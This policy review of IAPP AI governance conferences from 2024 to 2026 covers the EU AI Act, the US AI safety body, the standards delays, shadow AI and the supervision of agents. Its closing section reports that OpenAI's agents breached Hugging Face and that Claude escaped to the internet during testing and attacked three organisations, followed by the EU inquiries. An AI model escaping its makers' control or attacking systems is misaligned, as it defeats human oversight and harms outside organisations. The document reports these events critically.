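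The third official on the panel was Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models. She pointed to the gap between spending on AI development and on AI safety. Andrews's report gives no figures from her, and the gap is hard to measure because training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. But Kelly's conclusion doesn't depend on an exact number. She thought governments would struggle to keep up with the companies, and so should share resources instead of trying to "duplicate or compete".

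That summer NIST, the institute's parent agency, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. She later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. MeriTalk quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

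The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still evaluates advanced models, but in November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its last permanent director had resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of its senior officials to report to White House staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others hope the move will bring the center more influence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, so Kelly had good reason to worry about resources.

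### What the companies feared

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared AI to the printing press and electricity. He said printing presses were fairly cheap, whereas AI needs infrastructure more like power plants. Microsoft wanted to bring data centres to every part of the world, and Smith said he did not want the "technology powers" of the 21st century to replace the colonial powers of the 19th. But a country that uses a foreign company's data centres depends on that company, and Microsoft makes money by renting them out. Smith's answer was that democracies should govern the technology under the rule of law.

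According to the IAPP (2024), Smith called for a global "regulatory floor" (a minimum that countries may exceed) and saw one forming in the AI Act, the G7's guiding principles and a United Nations resolution on AI. Of the three, only the AI Act was binding, so outside Europe a company could have ignored most of this floor without being fined.

Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted more uniform rules. According to the IAPP (2024), he warned that AI policies would fragment unless regulators found common ground. He said politicians too often treat passing a law as success in itself, when the real tests are what it contains, whether it fits the technology and whether authorities can apply it "evenly across the world". Smith's floor would not meet the last test, because each country could still add its own rules.

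Different rules in each market cost companies money, for example when a developer has to prepare separate documents and tests for the same model. The effect on users is less clear, since uniform rules can be weak everywhere. Meta also had a more immediate interest in European regulators' decisions. On 14 June, nine days after Clegg spoke, it paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the request of the Irish data protection authority.

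Clegg thought fear was pressuring politicians, and complained that commentators had attributed intentions to algorithms. He said AI systems predict patterns and "don't know anything about the world". This was a weak reason for reassurance even in 2024, because the benefits software in the example can ruin a family's finances without having any intentions. By late 2026 companies were deploying many models as agents, and some had escaped their makers' control, so what these systems could do had become a more urgent question than whether they knew anything.

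Clegg appeared on stage with Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology. The IAPP's article does not quote her, so the public account of the session gives only the company's side.

Brittin, who ran Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that Google supported regulation but would not wait for it. He acknowledged many short- and long-term risks, but thought the greatest was "missing the moment". Delay can do serious harm, for example to patients who will never know that a tool could have detected their cancer earlier. But Google also earns more if people adopt AI quickly, and Brittin's argument gives no way to tell which products should be released quickly and which need another year of testing.

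Brittin said an Italian data regulator had told him that a fork can be used to eat spaghetti or to stab someone in the hand. "We don't ban forks, but we have consequences for their misuse," he said. The AI Act partly follows this logic by banning certain uses of AI rather than the technology itself. But the comparison fails when a system causes harm without being misused. The city's clerks may use the benefits software as the supplier intended and still accuse innocent people. For that reason, the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, as EU law has long required for medical devices.

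Dragoş Tudorache, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, disagreed that regulation threatened progress, arguing that the rules gave industry a sense of direction. He had a point, because a bank may be more willing to buy an AI system if it knows what the supplier has to prove. But Tudorache was defending his own law before anyone had tried to follow it, and he admitted that its success depended on "the institutions that we're creating, the standards we're going to develop". The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that he was too confident about how soon the rules would give industry that direction.

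### Vallor's mirror

Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh and once worked at Google as an AI ethicist, gave an opening keynote on 4 June. She praised AI systems that predict cancer, reduce sepsis and help to find landmines, all of which use specific data for a narrow purpose. But she worried that large language models were taking attention, talent and money away from such work, and using a great deal of energy. Brittin's missed opportunity could therefore also come from too much enthusiasm for large language models.

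Vallor argued mainly that AI mirrors humanity's values and past decisions. A model trained on records of what people did tends to repeat it, including the injustices. One of her examples was software that discriminated against Black patients. In an American case of this kind, an algorithm used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Vallor also mentioned the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, many from immigrant backgrounds, of fraud.

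Clegg and Vallor both rejected the idea of AI as a superior mind. Clegg used this argument to calm fears about the technology. Vallor said "there is nothing to fear from a mirror itself", but warned that people should fear losing their self-understanding, confidence, freedom and potential because of AI. People who believe that a machine has better judgment may stop making their own decisions.

The mirror metaphor works best for systems that copy past decisions. It is less helpful for the agents of 2026, which can send emails and break into computers. It also barely covers the dangerous abilities that Kelly's institute dealt with, such as writing malware.

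But Vallor's point still applies when a system works well. If the benefits supplier removed the bias and the software became more accurate than the clerks, the clerks might stop forming their own view of each claim, and after a few years nobody in the office would be able to spot a mistake or explain a decision to the mother. The Act tries to prevent some of this by requiring human oversight, including awareness that people tend to rely too much on a machine. An inspector can check whether the clerks are able to overrule the software, but it is much harder to check whether they would still be willing to.

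## Dublin 2025 and 2026: applying the AI Act, unfinished standards and European sovereignty

### Dublin 2025: rules without instructions

When AIGG moved to Dublin in May 2025, parts of the AI Act already applied. Since February, the Act had banned certain AI practices and required companies to make sure their staff knew enough about AI. The duties for general-purpose models would start in August, and the Code of Practice for those models was still a draft.

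Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister responsible for AI, opened the conference. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2025) quoted her as saying that AI governance "is not an obstacle to AI development". She argued that AI would spread widely only if the public trusted it, and that trust required safeguards. Her government was considering a central authority to supervise the AI Act in Ireland.

Companies complained mainly about the lack of practical guidance and the number of authorities. Cervera-Navas had warned about the latter in Brussels a year earlier. Each problem makes the other worse, because a company that doesn't understand a rule would normally ask its regulator. A hospital supplier whose software reads scans might have to ask a medical device authority, a data protection authority and an AI authority, and get three different answers. Roccia, who runs the IAPP's European office, suggested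 that companies build relationships with their regulators once they had identified them. That is easier for a multinational with a legal team in Dublin than for a small supplier. She also reported that the Act's staggered deadlines had helped.

In a keynote session, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Akara, an Irish robotics start-up, discussed how an organisation should begin. Roccia concluded from it that a company should first work out which problem it wants AI to solve, then put people from different departments in charge and choose a structure that suits its size and sector. It should also reuse its existing policies for other digital laws, and might use AI tools to help manage AI.

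This is sound advice for a company that buys AI. But two of the three companies on stage build some of the most capable models in the world, and Roccia's account contains nothing about how they test those models for dangerous abilities. Francesco Mosconi, a lead on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling team, was on the IAPP's speaker list and could have explained how Anthropic does it. His team works on safeguards against catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

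Roccia saw "a shift away from existential risks" towards near-term ones, such as robotics and job losses. This was one IAPP official's impression of the discussion, and it's unclear how much had shifted, since most speakers at the earlier events had also concentrated on near-term problems. Compliance staff have deadlines to meet and products to approve, so they would probably talk about near-term problems even if they privately worried about larger ones.

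The regulators in Dublin reassured companies about the workload. Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, said companies could add AI training to their existing GDPR and cybersecurity courses, according to Forvis Mazars. Other speakers suggested using the GDPR's register of data processing to track AI systems. Monitoring a system after launch was harder, though companies could adapt tools they already had, such as logs and access controls.

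### Compute, capital and energy

In June 2026 the opening speakers in Dublin were more concerned with why Europe builds so little AI. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI omnibus, described the pressure on EU institutions during the negotiations. He doubted that easier rules would change much, asking, "Who honestly believes regulation is what is truly holding back AI in Europe?" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*).

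McNamara blamed shortages of compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), capital and energy. Europe had roughly 5% of the world's computing capacity. Its start-ups moved abroad to find investors, and it lacked the infrastructure to power data centres for the most advanced models. Each shortage makes the others worse. A start-up that can't raise money can't rent thousands of chips, and investors are unlikely to pay for a data centre that must wait years for a grid connection.

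The 5% figure shows how far behind Europe is, but regulation could still be one of the causes, since strict rules may put off some investors. McNamara's argument is strongest for companies that want to train large models, which need huge amounts of money and electricity whatever the law requires. It is weaker for a small firm that sells a recruitment tool built on another company's model, because the firm needs little computing power of its own and complying with the high-risk rules could be one of its larger costs.

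McNamara wanted technological sovereignty, meaning that Europe would depend less on other countries for the chips, data centres and models behind AI. In Brussels two years earlier, Brad Smith had presented Microsoft's data centres as a benefit to the countries that hosted them, but politicians now saw relying on such companies as a danger. Hours after McNamara spoke, the Commission published a package of proposals that included faster permits for chip production and a goal of tripling Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years. That is growth of about 17% to 25% a year, which would leave Europe's share of global capacity unchanged if the rest of the world built as quickly.

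Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, agreed that Europe needed more infrastructure but defended the Act as "very much about enabling adoption because people need to trust the technology". She said Europe could have an advantage in healthcare, and that hospitals should use AI to improve treatment instead of simply buying it. She also addressed the previous year's complaints, saying that her office now ran a service desk for companies and could add recurring questions to later guidance.

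She made the same argument about trust as Smyth, and there was still no good way to test it. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, so nobody could compare hospitals that bought AI under them with those that bought it without them.

Sioli also talked about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and test serious security flaws at scale. Anthropic had given only a limited number of companies access to it that spring. Sioli said such new models made it even more important to address risks "before these systems enter the European market", and that the Code of Practice helped companies do so.

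Checks before market entry are useful if the danger comes from European customers using a model badly. They offer less protection against a model like Mythos, because a criminal or a foreign government could use it to attack a European hospital even if nobody in Europe could buy it. The AI Office also had little power to insist on anything when Sioli spoke, because the Code is voluntary and the office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August.

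### The omnibus and the missing standards

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus in November 2025, but talks in Brussels collapsed after 12 hours on 28 April 2026. Casovan asked whether companies should stop planning for an extension and prepare for the original August deadline. Negotiators reached a deal nine days after the collapse. Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, concluded that the deal left the Act's structure and risk-based approach intact.

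The omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). That was six days before the old deadline. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to the leasing trade association Leaseurope (2026).

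Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) noted. They were also the main subject of a Dublin panel that Casovan chaired. IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) lists the other speakers as Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry who advises the Irish government on AI, and Anita Prinzie, who co-leads work on a draft European standard for logging.

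Logging shows why companies find it hard to comply without the standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what went wrong, but it doesn't list those events in detail. The supplier of a recruitment tool could record only the time and result of each ranking, which might be too little to investigate a rejected applicant's complaint. It could instead keep the text of every CV, the version of the model and each occasion when a recruiter overruled the model. That would be much more useful to an investigator, but the supplier would be storing a great deal of personal data, which the GDPR discourages.

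Once there is a harmonised standard, the supplier can follow it and be presumed to comply. Until then, it has to decide for itself how to comply and defend that decision to an authority that has no agreed standard to judge it by. If it chooses wrongly, it may have to change the software and test it again. Its customers, meanwhile, can't write a contract that requires it to follow an unfinished standard.

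While they waited, companies could still have listed their systems, identified the high-risk ones, examined their data and decided who was responsible. But a company that put off the expensive engineering was behaving sensibly, and it benefited from the postponement.

According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start after it confirmed that enough support was available, including standards, common specifications and guidelines. The proposal also set a final date in case that confirmation never came. The adopted law has only fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if some standards are unfinished.

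Casovan reported that Prinzie gave the panel a timetable for the standards and said the groups writing them needed more technical experts. More experts would speed up the work and might make the results more practical. But writing a standard takes time, and large companies can spare engineers more easily than small firms or charities. Recruiting more volunteers could therefore give large companies even more say over what counts as compliance.

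Scannell concluded that lawyers would have to become "comfortable operating in deeply technical territory", and engineers would have to understand the law. Casovan admitted that she had hesitated to put policy and standards in the same session, but afterwards thought the two discussions belonged together. She also wrote that practitioners were realising that December 2027 left them little time.

Another change in the omnibus could make companies' fairness tests more complete. It widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as whether an applicant is disabled, to detect and correct bias. Companies may still prefer not to collect this data, because they would have to protect it and applicants might not want to provide it.

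A session on audits showed how new this work still was. In slides for *Audit Ready AI From AI Compliance to Assurance*, van der Zwan, César and Bowman (2026) advised companies to educate their auditors, because "you are the experts", and to prepare the employees whom the auditors would interview. Auditors who don't understand a system need help, but if they learn about it mainly from the company, they may not notice what it has left out. Hanser had warned in Boston in 2023 that there were too few trained auditors, and this advice shows one consequence of that shortage.

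### Shadow AI

Standards and audits only help with systems that a company knows it has. "Shadow AI" is AI that employees use for work without the company's approval. A sales assistant might pay €20 a month for an app that records client calls and writes summaries. The price is too low to need purchasing approval, so nobody checks where the recordings go. If a client asks the company to delete their data, the company doesn't know the app has it.

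Martin Woodward of the recruitment company Randstad led a panel on this subject in Dublin in 2026, with speakers from the consultancy BCG, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the law firm Bird & Bird. Casovan reported that the panel was also concerned about approved experiments, because business departments often introduced AI tools before anyone had set rules for them. The panel said the likely results were inconsistent standards, undocumented models, gaps in liability and weaker human oversight.

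The panellists proposed spreading governance across the business in the same way as the tools had spread, rather than asking companies to slow down. Anne Kleppe of BCG said that teams should set limits on a system while building it, instead of leaving problems for a review at the end. Each department would have people who understand AI governance, share lessons and report problems early. In the example, someone in sales could approve a call-summary app from a list of safe products, but would have to send anything more unusual to the central team.

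This would probably catch more tools than a central committee, because the people in the sales department know what their colleagues use. But they also have sales targets. If the same manager is responsible for both revenue and safeguards, a company needs someone outside the department who can overrule that manager. Casovan's account doesn't mention such a person.

The panel also thought that traditional technology governance did not suit AI, whereas many speakers in 2025 had recommended adapting existing processes. These views can both be right, because a GDPR register works well for recording reported tools but won't reveal unreported ones. Speakers in 2025 had often said that the horse had already bolted. Forvis Mazars extended the metaphor by advising companies to move the stable, meaning they should give employees approved tools good enough that they wouldn't look for others.

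Shadow AI also counts against Smyth and Sioli's argument that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, since many employees evidently adopt it without waiting for safeguards. The argument works better for people who don't choose the tool themselves, such as a patient whose doctor uses AI to read a scan.

### How to supervise an agent

The 2026 programme in Dublin included at least three sessions on agents. IAPP's *Supervising the Unsleeping* (2026) started from banking, where people have supervised statistical models for years through "management by exception". For example, a bank might set an alert that prompts staff to investigate when a credit model rejects more than 30% of applicants in a week. This works because the model produces numbers that the bank can compare with a limit. It works less well for a language model that writes free text, and worse still for an agent that makes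 its own plans and acts on them quickly.

Part of the difficulty is that agents can act faster than people can check their actions. Suppose an online shop's refund agent takes 1,000 actions an hour. If an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one, an hour of the agent's work takes more than eight hours to review. The shop would need at least nine reviewers for every agent, and hiring them would cancel most of the savings.

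The speakers proposed combining several controls, with people approving only certain steps and software monitoring the rest. The shop could let the agent pay refunds of up to €50, require an employee to approve larger ones, and use a second program to detect unusual patterns. Staff could also check a random sample. But a fraudster who discovered the limit could request many €49 refunds, and the shop would depend on the monitoring software to detect them.

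IAPP's *Human Out of the Loop?* (2026) likewise called for automated technical controls, and promised a method for deciding how much human oversight each agent needs. IAPP's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) raised the problem that reviewers may be biased themselves, which adding more reviewers would not solve. A recruiter who overrules the software mainly to help graduates of their own university makes the process less fair, even though the company can truthfully tell an inspector that a person reviewed every decision.

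An IAPP board member reached a similar conclusion about agents after attending AIGG in Dublin, a Washington meeting of the Future of Privacy Forum (a think tank) and IAPP Navigate within about a month. Incrementally Better's *Three Conferences, Too Many Thoughts* is unsigned, but the author is almost certainly Stephan Geering, the privacy and AI compliance officer at the education technology company Blackboard. What the author wrote about himself fits Geering, whom the IAPP (2026) appointed to its board in February and who was on the Dublin speaker list and the Future of Privacy Forum's advisory board. In an earlier post, Incrementally Better's *IAPP GPS 2026 reflections* (2026), he disclosed his seat on the board and said that his posts were personal views.

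Geering wrote that human approval of every action was "simply not a scalable approach" when agents perform hundreds or thousands of actions in a short time. He expected companies to move from having humans "in the loop" to having them "on the loop", where they watch the agent's performance and can intervene. He also wrote that speakers at various sessions said the AI Act does not easily accommodate this and recommended Singapore's framework for agents instead.

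The Act is somewhat more flexible than that criticism implies. It requires oversight that matches a system's risks and autonomy, and generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. The harder problem is proving to an authority that a given combination of alerts, samples and spending limits is enough. A finished standard would help with that, which is another reason the delay matters for agents.

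Geering also listed subjects he thought the three conferences had neglected. One was how companies comply with the high-risk rules in practice, including how they set up the required risk and quality management systems and how much work these take. He found "lots of open questions, not many answers", and thought this unsurprising while the standards were unfinished. His criticism covers all three events but applies especially to AIGG, because its selection rules favour practical sessions and speakers can't describe a process their company hasn't built yet.

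Another neglected subject was protocols, the technical rules by which agents communicate with tools, payment services and each other. Laws such as the AI Act mostly regulate one system at a time, but some risks come from the connections between systems. Geering's example was that agents often use the login of the person they work for. The agent can then open everything the employee can, the logs may not show which of them acted, and the company can't shut the agent out without locking out the employee. The programme in Seattle four months later did cover separate identities for agents.

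### Powerful models and the agents that escaped

Another Dublin session, IAPP's *From Principles to Practice* (2026), was advertised as explaining what developers of the most capable models should do under the Code of Practice, how the Code affects their customers and how the AI Office might enforce the rules. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It calls for developers to assess, among other things, whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether people could lose control of it.

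The two speakers were Laura De Boel of Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that sponsored the session, and Brendan Selby, a privacy lawyer at Google. They were well placed to explain what the Code requires and how burdensome it is for a developer to follow. But Google is one of the companies that the AI Office supervises, and nobody from the AI Office or an independent testing group was on the panel to say whether the developers' assessments were any good.

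Few others on the IAPP's speaker list worked on such risks. OpenAI, Google and Cohere had one speaker each, and their jobs were in privacy, consumer protection and public policy. Anthropic, which had sent three people in 2025, had none. The IAPP's main page for the event also lists Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute. He may not have taken part, because he is missing from both the speaker list and the page for the closing panel, where he was due to appear.

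According to IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2026), the speakers on that panel would debate which events could "most realistically shock governments into renewed regulatory zeal", and which warning signs companies should look for. A strong candidate for such an event emerged the following month, when news broke that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic also said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

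In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

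The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so lawyers dispute whether it applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not apply, Sioli's emphasis on checks before a model enters the market leaves a gap, because these agents did their damage during testing.

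The Dublin programme could not have covered these incidents, which became public after the conference. It did cover agents that act without human approval, but the examples in its session descriptions came from companies that use agents, such as banks and drug makers. A bank can limit what its own refund or payment agent does, but it can do little about an agent that escapes from a developer's laboratory and attacks it, except defend itself as it would against any other cyberattack.
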